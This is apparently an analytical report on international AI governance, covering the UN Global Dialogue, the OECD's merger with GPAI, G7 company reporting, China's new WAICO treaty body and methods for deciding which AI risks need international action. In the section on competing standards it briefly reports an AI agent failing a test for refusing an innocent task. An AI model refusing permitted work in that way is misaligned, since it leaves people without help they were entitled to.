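The joint secretariat consists of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's executive office (United Nations, 2026). ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first Dialogue. The UN's FAQ on the Dialogue lists four contributors that helped people from developing countries attend: the ASEAN Foundation, the German foundations Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Heinrich Böll, and the Slovak foreign ministry. None is an AI company, though paragraph 11 would allow AI companies to contribute.

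### Why no single UN office runs it

According to Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, governments were unwilling to give the whole job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the wider expertise of the agencies in the working group.

They also had reason to distrust the agencies, which compete for mandates and dwindling donor money. Oweke writes that the agencies lobby governments to take negotiating positions that would strengthen their own mandates. Some also give governments advice based on self-serving readings of the UN's rules. A body that ran the secretariat alone would probably have gained an advantage in the next round of fundraising.

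This is one negotiator's account, and the agencies would no doubt describe the same behaviour as offering their expertise. But ITU's recent activity fits the account fairly well. In July 2025, a month before the Assembly created the Global Dialogue, ITU held its own "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva. According to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), ITU organised the event with 53 UN entities, and people from about 170 countries attended. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) then offered the results as "a valuable input" to the Global Dialogue.

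A year later ITU's secretary-general helped launch another forum, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. Tanner and colleagues report that it first met on 8 July 2026, the day after the Global Dialogue closed, and made connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority. The Dialogue had just held a session on closing the same kind of gap. Connecting people is ITU's normal work, so this isn't improper, but it shows that sharing a secretariat doesn't stop a member from starting its own forum.

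Governments wanted the UN's role in the panel to be purely administrative, but in the Dialogue, at least, administrative work can easily give the UN influence. When the co-chairs asked for volunteers to help lead the themed sessions, they received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations. The United Nations' *Thematic Co-Leads for the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a letter from the co-chairs, says that they had "the initial analysis of the Joint Secretariat" to help them choose. The co-chairs, two ambassadors, made the decision, but with so many applications to read, they would naturally rely on that analysis.

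### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

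The United States took part in the meeting, but at a low level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), however, lists the country's absence among the meeting's weaknesses.

The organisers grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes: opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights. A member state and a non-government representative co-chaired the discussion of each theme, with help from UN bodies. The transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the facilitators for safety included the UN's computing centre and its office for disaster risk reduction. Neither specialises in testing frontier models, and the national institutes that do have no formal place in the Dialogue's secretariat.

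In September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary. It found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, not just access to it.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment and cooperation.
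- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

A government could accept all four points without changing any policy. Governments also didn't negotiate the text, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says reduces its political weight. The UN's FAQ says this was deliberate, so that every country could speak on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation. That seems a fair choice for a first meeting, but the summary isn't evidence that governments have agreed on anything.

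The national statements make the third point in particular look less settled. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Omitting human rights from one speech is weak evidence of opposition, since Japan and Türkiye have both adopted the OECD's AI principles, which include them. But the omissions do suggest that many governments came to Geneva mainly to discuss other issues.

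EJIL: Talk! considers access to the technology the most promising subject for real commitments because it fits the UN's development work. It is less hopeful about security. Participants often called for some coordination of rules, but said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The largest meeting of governments on AI governance so far therefore did little to settle which organisation should handle which risk.

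### What the critics found missing

Aneja and Gupta doubt that wider access is always good, because discussions of it tend to leave out who profits from the spread of "a brittle and risky technology". Their main complaint is that participants at the meeting seldom identified who had caused a particular harm or who should answer for it, though they acknowledged the power of a few companies and the possibility of government misuse. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits.

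Five civil society coalitions complained more about the format. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they said that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They also asked for help with visas. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

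The Geneva meeting produced little funding. The Secretary-General announced a network for AI capacity-building but could only press for a global fund. An online hub listed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, all voluntary.

The co-chairs of the next meeting can fix many of the format problems by May. They can't satisfy Aneja and Gupta, because the Assembly created the Dialogue for discussion, with no binding powers, and only the member states could change that.

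### What New York has to deliver

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, have a harder job than the first pair because, besides writing a summary, they have to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the result will go to the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Paragraph 8 of the resolution makes these consultations intergovernmental. Companies and civil society can send contributions for the co-chairs to take into account but won't be parties to the agreement.

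The Dialogue's survival depends on the same review as the panel's. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more. This deadline may help the co-chairs to get a text, but it may also tempt them to accept a vague one. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the central difficulty of a universal forum is that including every country makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

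The most useful text for coordination would name a lead organisation for each priority, but agencies that compete for mandates would have strong reasons to lobby against it.

### How the OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD had a smaller version of the same problem. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments, began in 2020 with 15 members, including the United States, India and the EU. It is separate from the industry-backed Partnership on AI. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France while running its own AI programme. This created two overlapping secretariats and two networks of experts.

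The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. Members extended the old one by six months and set up a working group, which proposed either keeping GPAI as it was and moving its secretariat out of the OECD, or merging. Members chose to merge, on terms set out in GPAI (2024). Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) called this an unexpected outcome for a project that had started with much larger ambitions.

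The merged partnership took in all 44 countries that belonged to either body: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Members from outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, whereas GPAI members had been paying €54,000 for the old secretariat. At the full rate, the eight non-OECD members would contribute €160,000 a year. The OECD's core budget covers most of the secretariat's costs.

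GPAI lost more in independence through the merger. It now works under the OECD's rules of procedure. All members have an equal say over its budget, but that budget has to pass as part of the OECD's. Governments also control what GPAI publishes, because their plenary, which decides by consensus, has to approve any report that carries the GPAI name. GPAI's expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo attend the plenary as observers without a vote. Experts can still run their own projects under a separate "affiliated" brand, but members get three weeks to comment first, and the projects get no money from GPAI's budget. The UN panel's scientists have much more freedom.

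In GPAI (2026), ministers "underlined the success of the integrated partnership", though they were judging their own decision. The partners said in 2024 that they would look for new members mainly among low- and middle-income countries, but both countries that have joined since are rich. Senegal is still the only African member, and China does not belong.

The entry conditions partly explain this. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* says that an applicant must adhere to the OECD's AI principles, have an active record on responsible AI, and be able to nominate experts with sufficient knowledge. Every existing member must also agree. A country that wants to join because it lacks AI experts may therefore not qualify.

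### Company reports under the G7 code

The OECD also works for the G7, which has no permanent staff. After agreeing the Hiroshima code, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply it. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025. In it, companies describe, among other things, how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The first round produced 25 reports.

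The OECD publishes and analyses the companies' answers but stresses that listing a company is neither an endorsement nor a certification, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reproduces a finding from the OECD's 2025 analysis that many of the companies were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. That finding largely describes what the companies chose to report about themselves, and the OECD, unlike the European AI Office, can't demand the underlying documents.

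A summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's observatory, recommends more structured guidance to make the reports easier to compare. It also recommends that companies disclose more about audits, so that readers can distinguish what a company has done from what it intends to do.

The OECD revised the form in May 2026. It now has separate questions for developers, companies that build applications on a model, and companies that only use AI, and it covers AI agents. It also follows other common risk-management systems, which should spare companies some repetition. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have promised to use the form, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google are missing from the list, although both reported in the first round. They could still report, because the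 OECD accepts reports at any time, but if they don't, adding more small firms wouldn't make up for losing two of the leading developers.

Support from the G7 leaders also looks uncertain. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the reporting process in the leaders' texts from their Évian meeting, three weeks after the relaunch. The OECD can keep the system running without the leaders' support, but it cannot itself press a reluctant company to take part.

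### Four tools compared

| Tool | Example | Duplication it removes | Rivalry it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secretariat | Four UN bodies run the Global Dialogue | Separate offices serving the same forum | Agencies still compete for mandates and donors, and start forums of their own |
| Merger | GPAI and the OECD's AI programme | Two secretariats and two expert networks | Between members and the many countries outside, including China |
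| Lending a secretariat | The OECD runs the reporting system for the G7 | A new G7 office doing work that the OECD can already do | Between the governments that set priorities and the organisation that does the work |
| Common reporting form | The questionnaire on the G7 code | Similar questions from several voluntary schemes | Between the code and binding laws such as the EU's, which make their own demands |

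A merger removes the most duplication, but it only works between bodies that already agree. GPAI had copied its principles word for word from the OECD's, and many countries belonged to both. ITU and UNESCO have different purposes, separate treaties and their own governing bodies, so the General Assembly couldn't merge them. A shared secretariat was probably close to the most the Assembly could ask for.

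Lending a secretariat is quick and cheap, but also easy to undo. GPAI depended on a borrowed secretariat until the agreement expired and its members couldn't negotiate another. A new oversight body that borrowed its staff would run the same risk, and losing trained model evaluators would harm it far more than losing conference organisers.

The reporting form is the easiest of the four to extend, because a company or country can use it without joining anything. The civil society coalitions in Geneva wanted governments to converge on existing frameworks, including the G7's, for transparency and incident reporting. The obstacle is partly the G7 label, because most UN members had no part in writing the code and none of China's leading model developers is on the list of pledges. The OECD could offer the same questions to the UN without the label. Companies would still be reporting on themselves,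 so someone with access to their models would have to check the answers.

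## The World AI Cooperation Organization: a second centre in Shanghai

While the UN and the OECD tried to connect existing bodies, China started a new one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. Its founding treaty has 37 signatories but isn't in force yet. WAICO mainly offers developing countries training and access to technology, which gives them an alternative to the UN and the Western institutes.

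### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The idea grew out of a 2023 Chinese initiative. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a public good under the UN.

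Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

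By SESEC's count, 16 of the 37 signatories are in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. No member of the G7 or the OECD has signed, and neither has India. Sources disagree about a few names. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) includes Egypt and Qatar among the original signatories, but neither is among the 29 original signatories listed by SESEC.

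The agreement takes effect after three states ratify it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, as Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports. No third state appears to have announced ratification by early December.

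### Functions, votes and money

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. It limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

- matching members that need AI with those that can supply it;
- cooperation on building AI capacity;
- aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards;
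- joint science and open-source development;
- promoting global AI governance in step with the UN's process;
- working with other international organisations.

Testing models isn't on the list. The Council, which takes the organisation's decisions, can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could probably create a testing group without amending the treaty. But that group would have no right to examine a company's model.

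The organization's priorities seem to have shifted since 2025. That year, Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. SESEC now lists the organization's work priorities, in order, as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Training courses and business contacts are easier for 37 governments to agree on than rules.

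The Council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would make a quorum and 17 votes could be enough to pass a decision. Magliveras describes no veto for China.

The early months are riskier because the organisation can start work with three members. If Laos became the third to ratify, China and Russia could hold a valid meeting without it, or outvote it. Magliveras worries that the organisation could become a bilateral arrangement if few others follow. The Council also still has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and a handful of members may settle these before other countries ratify.

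Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The organisation can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's work. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean paid services. The matching function makes company donations awkward, because a developer could donate in the hope of being introduced to customers, and the Council would have to decide whether that counts as distortion.

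WAICO isn't a UN agency, but its treaty commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of its Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules for AI. Such rules are some way off, because WAICO's functions are to align its members' rules and build consensus, and the treaty has yet to take effect.

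In August SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership, and it seems that no secretary-general has been announced since. The powers of the Council's chair are also unclear. Kazakhstan has offered to host the first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia.

### What China offers

At the 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. That is about 1,000 a year, far more than the IAEA trains, but a "place" could mean anything from a short seminar to a year in a laboratory. The pledge is China's, not the new organisation's, and it isn't clear what part the organisation will play in it or whether its members will have priority.

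According to Caixin Global, Xi also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and said that China would deploy its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries. Most of this would help people use AI. An official who learns to run a weather-warning system gains some technical skill, but doesn't necessarily learn how to tell when a model will fail.

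China's most useful contribution to testing may be its open-weight models, since a poor country can examine them without needing permission. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open-source work and called for mutually recognised standards, including for testing models. He also said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined the UN's capacity-building network.

### How officials and analysts see it

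Xi called the organisation a response to the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI, according to Xinhua. Officials from other member states have been more specific about what they want. Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, told the Astana Times that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules", as Kemelova reports. Kazakhstan wants to become the region's AI hub, and a regional office would help. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power.

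Western commentators mostly write about China's influence. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the founding as a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technology. Magliveras cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who suggests that China will use the organisation's work to sway discussions at the UN. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build and finance infrastructure abroad, and asks whether it will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. Chinese scholars have discussed the suspicion too. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had a segment on whether Americans see the organisation as a geopolitical instrument or a public good.

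A member could easily get training it badly needs while its ministries become used to Chinese systems and the standards built into them. This could happen without a Council vote, because China is the only member with a large group of leading developers and would probably supply much of what the organisation matches with members. The first contracts will be better evidence of this dependence than the speeches. If suppliers from Brazil or Malaysia win some of them, the worry about dependence on China will look less serious.

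### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking a matter to the institution most likely to give the desired result. The term comes from law, where a plaintiff who could sue in several courts picks the most favourable one. A government can also create a new forum when the existing ones don't suit it. China did this in Shanghai, where it can put development and sovereignty first. The United States also forum shops, since it opposed the UN's scientific panel but talked with its allies at the G7 about access to American models.

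Smaller states often use several forums at once, so a signature in Shanghai is poor evidence that a government has taken China's side. Kenya signed in Shanghai and also belongs to the network of AI institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed too, although they already belonged to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. Pakistan, another founding member in Shanghai, took over the presidency of the Digital Cooperation Organization's council in early 2026. That organization's member states had just started negotiating an AI treaty of their own, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait* (2026).

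### Where could Tanzania get a model tested?

Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants to run a Kiswahili medical advice line on a Chinese open-weight model. The ministry would need to know how often the model gives dangerous answers. Tanzania has signed the Shanghai agreement but isn't in the network of AI institutes.

| Where it could ask | What it could get | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
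| Shanghai | Chinese training places; later, perhaps, help in finding computing power | A test by people with no tie to the model's home country |
| UN | The scientific panel's evidence on errors in medical translation; possibly money, if the UN sets up its planned fund | Anyone to run the model |
| Network of AI institutes | Published testing methods and earlier results in Kiswahili | Membership, or any right to request a test |

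Kenya would probably be the best single partner. Its institute has already marked models' answers in Kiswahili for the network. There is no public record of Kenya having its own computing power, but Tanzania could ask for that power in Shanghai. Tanzanian doctors could write the questions, engineers could run the model on the borrowed computers, and Kenyan and Tanzanian staff could mark the answers. The ministry could then repeat the test when a new version of the model came out.

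This arrangement takes something from each forum, but it would be hard work for a ministry with few specialists. It also carries a political risk, because officials might hesitate to publish a bad result if China had supplied the model, the computers and the training. Tanzania should therefore settle who chooses the questions and who may publish the answers before it accepts the help.

A closed American model would be harder to test. Tanzania would need consent from the developer and perhaps the US government, which neither the Shanghai organisation nor the UN could give. With a closed Chinese model, the new organisation might be able to pass on Tanzania's request, but it couldn't make the company agree.

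### When competition helps and when it splits standards

Competition between forums usually widens access when they offer training, money or computing power. A country that gets 20 training places in Shanghai and ten from the UN can train 30 people. Some courses will overlap, but this matters little where experts are so scarce. A government with two offers can also bargain for better terms, such as a longer course or one that covers testing. Countries outside the Shanghai organisation might benefit too if the UN responds by financing its own fund or the institutes respond by admitting new members, but it is too early to tell whether either will happen.

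Standards are different because much of their value comes from being shared. In the network's test of AI agents, markers failed an agent for refusing an innocent task. If a group in Shanghai counted that refusal as safe, the same agent could score much better there, and its developer would advertise the better score. A health ministry in a third country would see two results for one product and could not easily compare them, and companies that sell in both markets would have to pay for two tests.

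Countries can reasonably differ on what counts as safe, because their laws and customs vary. They can still agree on how to run a test and report its results while each decides what it will accept. The kind of mutual recognition Guterres proposed would need at least that much agreement. A Shanghai working group could start from the network's best-practice document and add what its members need, such as tests in more African and Central Asian languages. Kenya, which belongs to both groups, would be well placed to propose this.

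## A method for deciding which AI problems need international governance

Shared testing methods are an easy case for international cooperation, because every country that tests models can use them. The case is less clear for many other AI problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several drawbacks of cooperation: governments lose some sovereignty, try out fewer kinds of rules, negotiate for a long time with countries that have other priorities, and find it harder to adapt the result to their own economy and culture. Governments therefore need a way to decide which problems justify these drawbacks.

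*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for deciding which AI problems need international governance. It uses four factors to judge how much states would gain from acting together in each of nine areas of AI policy.

### The four factors

Cross-border externalities are harms that people in one country suffer from AI built or run in another. A fraudster abroad might use a model from a third country to imitate the voices of a pensioner's relatives. The pensioner's government can warn its citizens, but it has little power over the developer or the fraudster.

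Regulatory arbitrage means moving to a country with laxer rules. United Nations University gives a hypothetical example in which one country requires strict stress tests of advanced models and another doesn't. Developers would find it cheaper to work in the second country, and the first might then weaken its tests to keep them.

Some states lack the capacity to govern AI well, even if they want to. A health ministry without engineers can't check a medical chatbot, however good the country's laws are. Other countries may suffer too, because criminals can run a service from a place where nobody can investigate it.

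Interoperability means that different countries' rules are compatible. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for shared technical standards, describes a system that counts as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its maker must go through overlapping assessments.

Compatible rules can help small companies, but they don't always. United Nations University points out that large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of sets of rules and small ones often can't, which is an argument for common standards. But *Position* warns that standards that are expensive to meet can also shut out small firms and companies in poorer countries. Whoever writes the standards also gains. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that countries skilled at getting others to recognise their rules could gain disproportionate influence, which gives China and the West one reason to compete over standards.

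### The nine policy areas

Dennis and colleagues chose areas from the governance of data, computing power and models. They found strong benefits from international action in five and lower or mixed benefits in four.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Checks by companies that rent out AI chips | Strong |
| Content provenance | Marking or tracing text, images and video that AI made | Strong |
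| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Recording and sharing news of AI failures | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures for finding and reducing a model's dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who gets advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
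| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

The different results for content provenance and training-data provenance are easy to defend. I-CONnect's *Governing A.I. Across Borders* discusses Californian laws on both and argues that provenance rules need global cooperation. This argument is stronger for content, because a mark that a Californian company puts on a fake video is useful abroad only if phones and websites there can read it. It is weaker for training data, because the company can describe its data to each government separately.

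### One strong area and one weak one

The next two examples illustrate how the factors work and are not Dennis and colleagues' own scoring.

All four factors favour international action on compute providers, which rent out chips in their data centres. ITU's *AI Governance Day* suggests that these companies could keep records for regulators, monitor what customers do and act against those who break the rules. If only one country made its providers identify anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, a customer with bad intentions could rent the chips elsewhere over the internet and release the finished model anywhere, so the harm would cross borders. Providers might also build their next data centres in a laxer country, a risk that ITU expects cooperation to reduce. Some countries that attract data centres have nobody who can recognise a suspicious training run. And if each country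 required different records, regulators would struggle to notice a customer who had spread its orders over several countries.

Uneven capacity is the only clear reason for countries to cooperate on bias mitigation. Many governments have nobody to audit software for bias and few tests in their own languages. The other reasons are weaker. If an employer uses software that unfairly rejects women, most of the harm falls on applicants in the employer's own country, and the employer can't escape that country's law by buying the software abroad. Compatible rules would spare developers some repeated audits, but countries disagree about which groups need protection and what fairness requires.

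Countries can share tests and training without adopting the same law. The Bennett School (2026) argues that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes, which it calls "functional equivalence". Its example is bias, where the EU relies on legal compliance and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN is more flexible. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, likewise recommends national governance or a lighter international role in the four weaker areas.

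Bias in a general-purpose model fits this conclusion less well. When a foreign model mistranslates medical terms in Tigrinya, the Eritrean and Ethiopian governments can't correct it, and the developer, which can, may have little commercial reason to. Whether a problem needs international governance can therefore vary within one policy area, so governments would do better to apply the factors to specific problems than to whole areas.

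### What the four factors miss

The results measure the benefits of cooperation, which a government still has to weigh against the drawbacks. They also depend on whether states share an interest, so the benefits can be rated low even when the problem is important. For example, the draft treaty on superintelligence starts by tracking chips, but Dennis and colleagues rate the benefits of cooperating on chip distribution as lower or mixed. One plausible reason is that countries that make or control advanced chips gain from restricting sales, while most others want to buy. A common rule would disappoint one side, even if it helped with verification.

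None of the four factors directly measures how much harm a problem could do. A later study helps with this.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they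 took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

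The average scores are so close that the order of these five means little. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic institutions, so 21% isn't the chance of a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than most. Some nominated themselves, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than experienced forecasters do. The study is therefore more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the odds of any one risk.

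The experts also judged who should deal with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3, although they were among the most vulnerable. Because the study put all governance actors in one group, it can't show which risks an international body should handle. Saeri and colleagues say only that some risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, may need international coordination because most laws apply within countries.

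The companies that supply computing power received a comparatively low responsibility score. This need not weaken the strong case for overseeing them, because the study's measure of responsibility combined who ought to act, who was able to act and who caused the harm. A cloud company may have done little to cause a danger and still be the easiest place to detect it. The category also included data suppliers, who can do much less about a training run.

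Two other risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the nine policy areas directly addresses either risk. Governments could apply the four factors to them too, and might decide that existing climate and labour organisations should take the lead.

### Choosing the institution

Dennis and colleagues offer a way to decide whether to act internationally, but not who should do it. For that, a designer needs further criteria:

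- Mandate: have member states already authorised the organisation to work on the problem?
- Expertise: does it have people who can do the work, or a reliable way to borrow them?
- Membership: does it include the states whose cooperation the task requires?
- Power: what can it do if a company or government refuses?
- Speed: how soon can it act after a warning?

Oversight of compute providers shows how these criteria can conflict. Most of the computing power in large AI clusters is in the United States and China, so an arrangement that left out either country would miss much of it. ITU includes both and writes technical standards, so it would be well suited to designing a common customer record. But its standards are voluntary, and it has to work with almost every government. The network of AI institutes is smaller and has more expertise in frontier models, so it could probably agree on warning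 signs sooner, but China isn't a member and the network can't compel anyone. The European AI Office can fine model developers, but its powers don't extend to a company that only rents out chips.

*Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* draws lessons from other international regimes and finds that a central organisation can be more efficient and politically powerful, but may also become slow and brittle. Strict rules make it harder to persuade states to join. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* concludes that no central body now has the capacity or authority to coordinate even the work on compatible rules.

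A designer should give most weight to the criteria that are hardest to change later. An existing mandate probably deserves the least weight, because governments can vote to widen it. An organisation can also hire or borrow experts, though hiring can be slow, as it was at the European AI Office. Persuading a rival power to join, or to accept inspections, is much harder. For compute providers, this is a reason to start with a forum that includes both the United States and China, even a weak one, and lend it the institutes' expertise. For urgent warnings about a new cyberattack, a small group that can act the same day may be more useful than one that includes every relevant country.

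### Borrowing from other fields

When no existing institution fits, governments can copy a procedure from one that handles a similar problem. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) matches about 25 problems in AI governance with precedents from other fields. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese companies and several foreign universities. These are some of the pairings:

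| AI problem | Proposed mechanism | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Countries perceive and classify risks differently | An internationally agreed way to classify risks | The IAEA's scale for nuclear and radiological events |
| Police struggle to pursue AI misuse across borders | Standard procedures for joint investigations and sharing evidence | The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime |
| A crisis is too big for one country | Rapid joint action, such as suspending an experiment or halting a model's deployment | The emergency committee under the World Health Organization's health regulations |
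| People can't trace AI-generated content | Compatible ways to authenticate content | ISO and IEC standards |
| Companies, governments and the public have conflicting interests | Mediation and arbitration | The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure |

The institutions in the last column are examples to learn from, and the framework doesn't put them in charge of AI. The Budapest Convention is a close match for AI fraud, because investigators need much the same evidence as they do for other online fraud. The health committee only gives advice, so copying it wouldn't create the power to halt an AI model. Agreeing on an AI risk scale would be difficult, since many AI harms can't be measured the way radiation can. Saeri and colleagues had trouble making a given level of harm mean the same thing for deaths, money and democratic rights.

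The World Internet Conference also proposes matching the level of discussion to the danger. Experts would handle routine risks, specialised organisations would handle risks in their own sectors, and senior officials or ministers would take over when a risk could affect whole societies. This would sensibly spare ministers from routine questions, but the proposal relies on the UN scientific panel to help classify the risks. Deciding which risks deserve a minister's attention comes close to making the kind of recommendation that the panel is not allowed to make.

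### Military AI and the limits of a mandate

Governments can also divide risks by keeping a subject out of a mandate. The UN General Assembly limited both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain" in the preamble to its 2025 resolution. It gave no reason, but the exclusion probably made consensus easier, because no military power had to worry that the panel would examine its weapons. The panel also doesn't have to assess systems that armies keep secret. The United States still voted against the panel's members later.

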